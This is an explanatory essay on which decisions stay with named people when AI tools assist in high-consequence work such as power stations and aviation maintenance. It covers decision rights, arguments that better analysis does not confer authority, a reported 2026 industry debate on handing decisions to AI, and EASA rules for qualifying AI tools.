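# Which decisions stay with people when AI assists in high-consequence operations

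## What a decision right is and how a decision divides into steps

Operators of power stations, airlines, spacecraft, hospitals and armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret evidence and recommend actions. Most still leave certain decisions to named people: approving an action, accepting a known risk, and certifying that a machine or a piece of work is fit for use. A reserved decision is one that a rule or policy leaves to people alone.

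*Human factors in high consequence manufacturing systems* (1997), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the common definition of a high-consequence operation: a system in which severe or catastrophic accidents are possible. Its examples include nuclear power plants, airlines, dams and large-scale food processing. The definition depends on how bad an accident could be, so a dam qualifies no matter how rarely dams fail. The paper also notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal each had several causes, and that human error was a critical one in all three. Leaving a decision with a person therefore does not by itself guarantee safety.

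### Decision rights and analytical support

A decision right is the recognised power of a named person or office to make a particular decision for an organisation. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as the right to decide on an action and to take it. The holder has power in the sense that their decision takes effect. Jensen and Meckling trace that power to the state's readiness to enforce it, and they add that the word "right" implies no moral approval. Someone can hold a decision right and use it badly, even when a colleague without one knows better. Decision rights can also be narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a machine operator may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the money.

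Analytical support is the work of gathering, interpreting, predicting, drafting or recommending, without power to commit the organisation. It matters because the people with the relevant knowledge often do not have the right to decide. Jensen and Meckling describe two remedies, which are to pass the knowledge to whoever holds that right or to give the right to someone who already has the knowledge. The choice depends on how hard the knowledge is to transfer. They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook is not enough.

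An organisation that has an AI tool report to a manager is trying the first remedy, and one that lets the tool act by itself has chosen the second. The first can fall short in a way their textbook example suggests. The tool can pass a single number to the manager as easily as a price is passed on, but the manager may not get the grounds for it.

### Authorising, accepting a risk and certifying

Suppose an AI tool at a power station reads vibration data from a generator and estimates a 2% chance that the generator will fail before the next scheduled maintenance shutdown. A vibration engineer checks the data and the estimate, and recommends keeping the generator running. The shift manager authorises continued running. The station director accepts the risk of a failure before the shutdown. During the shutdown, a contractor repairs the generator, and an inspector from an independent body certifies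 the repaired machine. Real stations may assign these separate acts to other roles, or two of them to the same person.

Authorisation is the act that permits or orders a specific action to go ahead. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority similarly for research teams that include AI. In that paper, authority belongs to whoever may turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action. It is specific to each action, so permission to propose does not include permission to approve, stop or reassign. An AI agent acting as critic may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it. The generator's vibration engineer might likewise be able to report a fault but not to shut the machine down. The shift manager might have the power to shut it down but not to postpone the outage.

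Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite a known remaining danger, made by someone entitled to make it. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) assign each such decision to one accountable individual and do not allow a committee to make it. They also describe a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The tool's 2% covers only the likelihood, and only in part, because NASA treats likelihood as the probability of the whole sequence from source to consequence within a stated time, and asks for an account of the uncertainty around it. The station director would need to know how uncertain the 2% is, and whether "failure" means a hot bearing that forces a shutdown or a rotor that breaks apart with people nearby.

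Even a reliable 2% estimate is not enough to decide whether to keep running the generator. Let *p* be the chance of failure, *L* the loss if the generator fails and *C* the cost of stopping early. On money alone, running on is cheaper when *p* × *L* is less than *C*. When *p* is 0.02, that means a failure would have to cost less than fifty times as much as an early stop. The vibration data don't show that ratio or how much weight an injury should have. Another Sandia paper, *An examination of the consequences in high consequence operations*, warns that the consequences the public will accept often differ greatly from the measures that risk analysts propose.

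Authorisation applies to an action and risk acceptance to a danger, but they are easy to confuse because one signature sometimes gives both. The shift manager authorises running the generator, and may have to do so again at every shift. The director accepts the danger, and that acceptance can apply to many separate authorisations until it expires or the evidence changes.

Certification is a formal statement by an entitled person or body that an item, design or piece of work meets its requirements. International standards use the word more narrowly. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, quotes the standard definition, "third-party attestation". A third party, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), is independent of the item's provider and has no interest in the item as a user. The generator's inspector fits that description, but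 a repair contractor who signs off their own work does not, and the standard term for the contractor's statement is a declaration. In ordinary engineering usage, people often call both statements certification.

Attestation in turn means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the item fulfils its specified requirements. The Gaia-X glossary entry *Attestation* reproduces this wording, along with the standard's note that the resulting assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The need for a decision matters for AI because a test result, such as a printout showing normal vibration after the repair, becomes part of a certification only when someone entitled to do so decides that the evidence meets the requirements. The certificate also doesn't establish how much danger remains, since a machine can meet every written requirement and still fail.

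At the invented station, the four functions look like this:

| Function | What AI may contribute | The human act | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical support | Reading the data, estimating the 2%, drafting a recommendation | The engineer checks the analysis and signs it | Report with the data, the tool's version and the uncertainty |
| Authorisation | Options and their likely effects | The shift manager permits running | Log entry with the action, its conditions and the time |
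| Risk acceptance | Scenarios, likelihoods and estimated losses | The director agrees to run the danger | Signed acceptance with the reasons and an expiry date |
| Certification | A comparison of test results with requirements | The inspector decides that the machine meets them | Certificate with the machine, the requirements and the signatory |

### Two ways of dividing a decision

Economists and engineers have each divided decisions into steps, for different purposes. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain how organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear much of the financial result of their own decisions. Large corporations are the familiar case, and nonprofits and big professional partnerships are others. They divided the decision process into four steps:

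- Initiation: generating proposals.
- Ratification: choosing which proposals to carry out.
- Implementation: carrying out the chosen ones.
- Monitoring: measuring how well the decision-makers performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

The same people usually propose a course of action and carry it out, so Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation together as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations of this kind assign management and control to different people. A manager who could propose, approve and execute a plan with other people's money could use it to serve private interests, and requiring someone else to ratify the plan makes that harder. Accountants apply the same principle on a small scale when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also record the payments.

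The separation does not require two classes of people. One manager can propose some decisions and ratify others, as long as nobody has sole control of both sides of the same decision. In a small firm where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen expect those people to keep all four steps and to own most of the firm, so that they bear the losses from their own mistakes. In a large organisation, where knowledge is spread over many people, separation lets those with the relevant knowledge make proposals while others keep a check on them.

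At the station, the engineer's recommendation to keep running is the initiation step. The shift manager and the director ratify it, each for a different purpose, and the operators implement it. Monitoring comes afterwards, and for the AI tool it would include checking whether machines rated at a 2% risk of failure fail about one time in fifty.

The management theory paper *Owners vs executives and decisions vs control* objects that "decision management" and "decision control" are undefined and do not describe what happens in organisations. It also argues that nobody can control a decision, only the implementation and outcomes of a plan. The charge about definitions seems too strong, since Fama and Jensen define each term by the two steps it contains. The objection to "control" has more merit, because ratifying a proposal is itself making a decision, and the word can make it sound like checking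 a decision somebody else has already made. The station director who signs the risk acceptance is deciding whether to take the risk, regardless of the engineer's conclusion or the tool's output.

The engineers' division comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. The generator tool might collect and analyse vibration data with almost no human help and suggest a course of action, but have no connection to the controls. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that designers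 should choose carefully, partly because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an engineer who once read the vibration traces now reviews an estimate.

The two schemes put the boundary between informing and deciding in different places. In the four-stage model, it falls between analysis and selection, so the 2% is information and picking "run on" from the available options is a decision. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, it falls between initiation and ratification, because even a complete proposal commits nobody.

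The two divisions describe the tool's recommendation to run until the outage differently. An engineer using the four-stage model would say that the station has partly automated decision selection. On Fama and Jensen's division, the tool has only helped to initiate a decision. Both descriptions are accurate, because the tool has helped with the choice but has exercised no decision right. At this point, formal authority, the right to decide, can also differ from real authority, the effective influence over the outcome.

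Neither scheme can replace the other. Fama and Jensen's "initiation" covers everything from the first sensor reading to the finished proposal, so it is too coarse to describe what an AI tool does. The four-stage model has no separate place for ratification, so an automatic choice and a director's signature would both fall under "selection". Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning also agree with their colleague Kaber that models based on human information processing, such as this one, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the stages to label a tool's functions than to predict what a control-room crew will do.

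### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Discussions of AI oversight often use fewer terms. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the system act by itself and can intervene. *Beyond Levels of Automation* presents these phrases, together with "out of the loop", as degrees of human involvement and control. If the station allowed its tool to reduce the generator's load when vibration rose, an operator in the loop would approve each reduction first, while an operator on the loop would see the reductions happen and could cancel them.

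A reader cannot tell from either phrase who holds the decision right. The operator who confirms each reduction may be under instruction to accept whatever the tool proposes unless an alarm sounds. That operator is in the loop but decides very little, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce that further. The station director may have set the rule months earlier and still hold the right while asleep at home and, in the ordinary sense, out of the loop. An operator on the loop may be allowed to stop the machine but not to restart it.

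Other writers have tried to separate the questions that the loop phrases combine. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats the level of automation and the level of human control as two dimensions, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) allocates decisions by risk. Under its scheme, AI may decide routine, low-risk matters by itself and may propose decisions of moderate risk under human supervision. In high-risk work such as surgical robotics, AI only supports people, who make the final decision. The paper adds that the people in charge must understand how the system reaches its results and be able to intervene effectively. For instance, when a physician corrects an AI diagnosis, the correction must take effect.

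Liu and Xu come closer to describing a decision right than the loop phrases do, because they ask whether the human choice settles the outcome. But "people make the final determination" does not specify which people. At the station, approval from either a trainee operator or the director would satisfy it. NASA requires one accountable individual for each risk acceptance, which specifies who decides, but only for accepting risk. The station would still have to name who may authorise continued running and who may certify the repair.

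## Why being better at analysis does not give a system authority

Even if the power station's tool became better than every engineer at predicting generator failures, the station would still have to name who may authorise continued running and who may accept the risk. Someone could propose the tool itself, but there are four arguments against the idea that its accuracy alone gives it that right.

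| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Knowing what should be done does not by itself give anyone the right to decide it. Better analysis is a way of knowing what should be done. | Better analysis does not by itself give a system the right to decide. |
| Values | Acting on a probability requires a judgement about which error would be worse. The probability does not contain that judgement. | An accurate probability does not settle what to do. |
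| Delegation | In an organisation, a decision right comes from law or from someone with power to grant it. Good performance is neither. | A system cannot acquire a decision right by performing well. |
| Answerability | Whoever holds a high-consequence decision right must be able to answer for the decision and bear sanctions. An AI system cannot do both. | An AI system should not hold such a right. |

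Only the argument from answerability would rule out giving AI a decision right on purpose. The others leave that open.

### Expertise and entitlement

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by command. Even if someone knows what should be done, the question of who should rule remains open, so he asks such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In one of his examples, patients have good reason to defer to a doctor's expertise, but the doctor's right to perform procedures on them comes mainly from their consent.

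In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A tool with an excellent record on generator failures is a theoretical authority on them, but it is a fallacy to treat it as a practical authority for that reason alone.

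Estlund was writing about states, whose citizens mostly never consented to be ruled. He argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are merely mistaken, and their doubts about who the experts are can block the experts' claim to rule. At a power station, this test has less force for the staff, who agreed to take instructions when they took the job, than for the neighbours, who may bear part of the danger without having agreed to anything.

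The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argued that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability test comes close to a circular defense of democracy. Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that the question can have a good answer, but he argues in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that the experts' argument lacks a premise linking expertise to authority. Caplan shows that majority rule also needs such a premise, but he does not supply one for the experts.

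Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. A coin toss would be a fair way to settle a trial, but nobody would feel bound by it. A jury's verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. By the same reasoning, if the station director's decisions were no better than chance, the tool's record would be a strong reason to change the procedure. The director's decision stands until someone with the power to change the procedure does so.

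Research on automated decisions has focused more on fairness than on authority. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) note that little of it addresses why the people who control such systems are entitled to make the decisions. Buying a more accurate tool would not give the station's director authority over more decisions.

### Which error is worse

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is a classic statement of the argument from values. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares testing a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. We would demand much more confidence about the drug,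 for ethical reasons.

The generator example illustrates the same point numerically. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) sets out a standard rule for rational choice: for each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results, then pick the option with the highest total. If *p* is again the chance of failure, *L* the loss it causes and *C* the cost of stopping early, the station should stop the generator once *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, provided that stopping prevents the entire loss.

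| What the loss includes | Cost of stopping | Loss from failure | Threshold (*C*/*L*) | Expected loss from running at 2% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage and lost output | 0.4 million | 10 million | 4% | 0.2 million | Run |
| The same, plus possible injury | 0.4 million | 30 million | 1.3% | 0.6 million | Stop |

The tool's estimate is 2% in both rows, and only the value somebody placed on possible injury has changed. The decision also depends on how much of the loss a stop would prevent. If it prevented only half, the thresholds would double to 8% and about 2.7%, and the station would keep running in both cases.

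People also have to choose the rule. Jeffrey discusses an alternative called minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, and describes it as "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". With these figures, minimax would mean stopping the generator at any risk above zero, because losing 0.4 million is better than losing 10 million. Jeffrey thought such caution was sometimes wise, but that nobody had explained when.

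Rudner and Jeffrey disagreed about what the analyst should do. Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, so no single verdict can serve both the vet and the physician. He concluded that the analyst should report the probability and let each of them decide. The station follows his advice when its tool reports 2% and the director decides whether to accept it.

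Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that analysts need not "accept" that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view and admitted that its difficulties might be fatal. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele later revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

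Rudner's point applies to software too. Whoever sets a tool to show a red warning at 3% has already weighed the two errors, and an operator who sees only the colour receives that judgement along with the evidence. Deciding what a test of the software shows can involve a similar judgement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which models scored poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. Policies could become less effective if researchers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, while the opposite mistake could harm the people the policies were meant to help.

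The argument from values shows that somebody must weigh the errors, but not that a human must do it. An AI system could estimate the cost of injuries from past cases, or predict that the director would put the total loss at 30 million. Predicting the director's choice is different from being entitled to make it, but justifying why people should keep the weighing requires one of the other arguments as well.

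### Where authority in an organisation comes from

The law gives a company's powers to its board, the board appoints a chief executive, and further appointments lead to the station director. An engineer who has made better predictions than the director for ten years has a good case for promotion, but does not become director until someone makes the appointment. Likewise, an AI tool with the same record does not have the director's authority until someone grants it.

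Good performance can give a system authority in the sense of influence, but it does not transfer the formal right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state as having de facto authority when people generally obey its rules because many of them believe it has genuine authority. A control-room crew that always follows a reliable tool has given it something similar. Under the law of agency, apparent authority can also have legal force, and a company may have to honour a deal made by someone it allowed to appear authorised. That power still comes from the company's conduct, not the agent's skill.

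The argument from delegation therefore holds as an account of how decision rights arise, but it does not settle who should receive them. Whether people can lawfully delegate a decision to AI depends on the decision and the country. Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the responsible minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions under the minister's control, and treats the results as the minister's own decisions. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions. If a law reserves a decision for a licensed person, a company cannot assign it to software through an internal policy.

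Under the Australian law, the program produces the decision but the minister still holds the power. Lawmakers would have to go further to give a system a decision right in its own name, because legal rights and duties generally belong to people and to bodies such as companies. They would also have to ask whether the change was wise. Tasioulas (2024) raises that question about courts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, which considers AI tools that would replace human judges rather than assist them.

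### Answering for a decision

People who make high-consequence decisions usually have to explain them and face penalties if they decided badly. For example, a director can lose their job or a pilot their licence. The risk of a penalty encourages them to decide carefully, and the explanation gives people who were harmed an answer from someone who could have chosen differently.

An AI system can meet part of this requirement by logging the data it used and producing an explanation on request, and better systems may produce more accurate explanations. Sanctioning a system is harder. The station can withdraw a tool after a bad decision, but the station and perhaps the supplier bear the loss. Developers can also penalise bad outputs during training, which changes how a system behaves later. This correction is useful, but it would hardly satisfy an injured worker who wanted someone to answer for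 the decision.

Companies complicate this argument because they hold decision rights even though they cannot go to prison. They can, however, pay fines from their own assets, and lawmakers could similarly require an AI system to carry insurance or a compensation fund. That would compensate victims, but whether it would be enough depends on whether sanctions are also meant to assign blame. The argument also doesn't support naming a person who has no real control over the outcome, because that person could not properly answer for it, even if they took the blame.

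### The case for deferring to the better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a premise of the kind that Estlund found missing. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "normal justification thesis", is that an authority is justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement. He adds that the directives should be based on those reasons and should then replace them when people decide what to do.

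The station director already wants to avoid both injuries and needless shutdowns. If following the tool's instructions to run or stop would serve those aims better over many decisions than the director's own judgement, then on Raz's account the director has good reason to follow the tool and stop reweighing the vibration data. The tool's instructions already reflect that data, so the director would be counting it twice.

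Overriding an accurate tool can make decisions worse. Suppose the tool gets 95 out of 100 run-or-stop decisions right, and the director reverses ten of them at random. On average, 9.5 of those ten were right and 0.5 were wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 95 to 86. To keep the number at 95, the ten reversals would have to include all five of the tool's mistakes.

Research on human judgement gives this worry some support. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas, mostly in health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a few studies. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule the results.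 Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

Hiring for such jobs differs from running a generator because mistakes do less damage and the firm makes the same kind of decision many times. It can also be hard to tell whether an override helped. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that researchers can sometimes use the data only to put upper and lower bounds on an alternative decision-maker's error rate. The same problem arises with generators, because if the station stops one early, nobody can learn whether it would have failed.

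Raz's account also sets conditions that a more accurate tool might not meet. *The Service Conception* lists the normal justification thesis as the first of three. The second is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which is plausible for a worn bearing but much less so for whom to marry or how to vote. The third is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition that Placani examines critically in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Such beliefs are difficult to form at the station because failures are rare. Among a hundred similar generators, a true risk of 2% would produce two failures on average and a risk of 4% would produce four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

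*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority must correct for the weaknesses of the people who obey. That authority fails if obeying brings back much the same problem. A director who cannot judge vibration data might be equally unable to judge when the tool is working outside the conditions it was built for. *Against Deference to Authority* offers a more moderate policy than Raz's, arguing that a habit of obeying the state that people can break for good reason would probably lead to better outcomes than complete deference. Under this policy, the station's director would normally follow the tool but would overrule it after learning that a sensor had come loose.

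Stephen Darwall raises a more basic objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), arguing that Raz gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A driver may get home sooner by following a navigation app, but the app has no right to be obeyed, and a driver who ignores it wrongs nobody. Darwall seems right about authority over other people. Raz's argument can still give the director a good reason to follow the tool, or to ask the company to let it act alone, but it does not give the tool the director's authority.

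### What better AI would change

The simplest reason for leaving decisions to people is that they judge better, but that reason weakens as AI improves. One version of the argument from entitlement weakens too. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter doubts that expertise can support political authority because robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. If AI supplied that expertise, her argument would weaken, but Estlund's would not, because he already grants that some people know better.

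The argument from values still holds when forecasts improve, but it applies to fewer judgments as they approach certainty. If the tool could establish that the generator would definitely fail on Thursday, the director would no longer need to weigh a false alarm against a missed failure. Someone would still have to weigh the consequences of stopping against the loss, including any injuries. Better performance doesn't affect the argument from delegation; only a change in the law or a deliberate grant of authority could. Better explanations would meet part of the demand for answerability but would not resolve the question of sanctions.

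### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI far more capable than people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, described a common view inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. It says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that if AI proves better than people at preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. This reasoning closely resembles Raz's.

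Mills quoted a February interview in which Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". She also reported that he expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. By contrast, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

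Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

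The two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

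A month earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had criticised what he called the industry's "silent consensus", the belief that AI will inevitably take over running institutions, whether or not people think that is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said in a lecture, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He conceded that he could be wrong, and that people might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

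Amodei's reply depended on distinguishing government by AI, which he opposes, from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He described his view of those tasks as mixed and said that more automation would save lives in many cases. A power station's decisions do not fit neatly into either category. Keeping a generator running until the next outage is a particular task, and a tool could handle all of it, from reading the sensors to operating the switch. But it also exposes workers, and perhaps neighbours, to a danger that someone must have the authority to accept.

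## What an AI analysis must pass before people rely on it

The station director who accepts the risk of running the generator relies on the tool's estimate of that risk. If the tool estimates a 2% chance of failure and the true chance is 10%, the director has accepted five times the risk stated on the form. Before anyone acts on an estimate, the station therefore needs either to check it or to have evidence that the tool is reliable enough to use without checking each result.

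### Verifying the output or qualifying the tool

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) advises that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It applies this principle to AI tools in approved organisations, such as licensed maintenance firms. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

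Independent verification means checking a result without relying on the tool that produced it. Tool qualification is evidence that a tool is dependable enough for people to use its output without full independent verification.

Some outputs are easier to verify than others. The station's vibration engineer can check a sensor reading by taking another with a handheld instrument. The 2% failure estimate is harder to check, because the generator will either fail or not, and neither result would show that 2% was right. The engineer would need a separate estimate, perhaps from a physical model of bearing wear or the failure records of similar machines. An engineer who only confirms that the right data went in and that 2% looks reasonable is still relying on the tool for the estimate.

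EASA's rule resembles an older one for the software tools that help developers write and test aircraft code. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, published the current version of its main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, in 2011. Under that standard, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the evidence they need at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on what a fault in the tool could do and on how critical the aircraft software is:

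| What a faulty tool could do | Example | If a software failure could be catastrophic | If its effects would be minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | A program that generates code | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its results to justify dropping other checks | A code analyser that replaces some testing as well as code review | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
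| Miss an error | A program that compares test results with expected ones | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, developers state what they need the tool to do and show that it does this in the setting where they will use it. At TQL-1, they also need detailed evidence of how the tool's makers designed, built and tested it. A qualification covers a particular version and use, so developers have to reassess it when either changes.

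The standard's requirements are lowest for tools whose only possible failure is missing an error, since other checks may still catch it. That reasoning applies to AI only where such checks exist. If a tool screens images for cracks and nobody looks at the images it passes, there may be no other check until the next inspection.

### A crack-screening example

Suppose a maintenance firm's AI tool screens 1,000 inspection images, 10 of which show cracks. The tool correctly flags 95% of the images that show cracks and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 images with cracks and 19.8 of the 990 without, or about 29 in total.

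An inspector who reads only the 29 flagged images finds that about two in three are false alarms. Nobody looks at the other 971 images, which contain half a crack on average. Over twenty such batches, the firm would miss about ten of 200 cracks, or one in twenty. Since "no crack" is also an output and the inspector has relied on it without checking, the firm has not fully verified the tool's work and would need to qualify the tool under EASA's rule.

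An inspector who reads all 1,000 images does not rely on the tool. Skipping most of them is very tempting, however, because only about one unflagged image in 1,900 contains a crack, compared with one in 100 across the whole batch.

So far, the example has assumed that the inspector spots every crack in the images they read. If the inspector finds only 90% of them, and tends to miss different cracks from the tool, the averages change:

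| Procedure | Cracks caught by a perfect inspector | Cracks caught by a 90% inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 images without the tool | 10 | 9.0 |
| Read only the 29 flagged images | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| Read all 1,000, then compare with the tool and re-examine disagreements | 10 | 9.95 |

The last row assumes that re-examination settles every disagreement correctly. With the 90% inspector, screening saves 97% of the reading but catches fewer cracks than the inspector would alone, because a crack is reported only if both the tool and the inspector detect it. Reading everything and then consulting the tool catches the most cracks but saves no reading time. Its advantage shrinks if the inspector and the tool tend to miss the same faint cracks. It may also shrink if the inspector sees the tool's marks first, because automation bias can make people less careful with unmarked images.

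EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning discusses a similar tool. A portable infrared camera photographs heated aircraft parts, and the AI highlights possible damage and classifies its type and severity. The inspector decides whether the part is sound, has only allowable damage, or needs repair or a closer look, and then signs off the inspection. EASA expects the tool to make inspections more consistent, partly because much maintenance happens at night and inspectors' attention varies over the day. It also warns that inspectors who are very confident in the system may check less thoroughly when it reports no defect. The signature alone would not show how thoroughly the inspector checked.

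If the firm wants inspectors to read only the flagged images, it needs evidence about the defects the tool misses. EASA compares providing this evidence to calibrating ordinary test equipment, for which aircraft manufacturers specify test pieces with artificial defects. The firm would train the tool on a data set that the manufacturer defines, then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly.

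A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more cracks. A tool that finds 75% of cracks would still find all the cracks in a ten-crack test about 6% of the time (0.75^10). With 59 cracks, a tool that finds 95% would get a perfect score slightly less than 5% of the time. A firm that wants 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95% would therefore need a perfect score on 59 cracks, or a larger test that allows some misses. The result would still apply only to cracks like those in the test. EASA would restrict each version of its infrared system to the type of structure it was trained for, much as human inspectors are qualified for particular methods and structures.

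Reading a random sample of the unflagged images is a possible compromise, but a sample of 100 from one batch would contain a missed crack only about one time in twenty. Over hundreds of batches, sampling could show whether the tool's performance was getting worse, so it is better suited to monitoring a qualified tool than to replacing qualification.

### Where automatic decisions begin

EASA also sorts AI systems by how they share work with the person using them. EASA's September 2026 paper lists four broad levels, numbered 0 to 3, from its AI Roadmap of 2023. EASA's concept paper divides Levels 1 to 3 in two and states how much authority the user keeps at each:

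| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Not stated |
| 1A: Human augmentation | Helps the user gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B: Human assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| 2A: Human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts automatically, while the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
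| 2B: Human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions fairly independently, while the user can still intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A: Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while the user can override it when safety or security requires, after an alert | Limited |
| 3B: Non-supervised advanced automation | Operates with no user involved | Not applicable |

Automatic decisions begin at Level 2A. At Level 1B, a system may suggest a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes. At Level 2A, it may decide to continue an automatic landing at the height where the crew must either land or go around, but the pilot can still overrule it.

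EASA says the user has "full" authority at Level 2A even though the system makes decisions. It defines authority as the ability of the user or the system to make decisions without the other's approval, and at this level the pilot can override everything the system does. Readers can't tell from this label, or from the phrase "in the loop", who in the airline has the right to decide or whether the pilot has enough time to use the override.

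The boundary is less clear for actions than for decisions. The concept paper says that Level 1 systems may carry out some actions automatically without changing their classification. It also assigns Level 2A to an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has made the decision. An applicant with such a system could find support for either level, and EASA advises assuming the higher one when in doubt.

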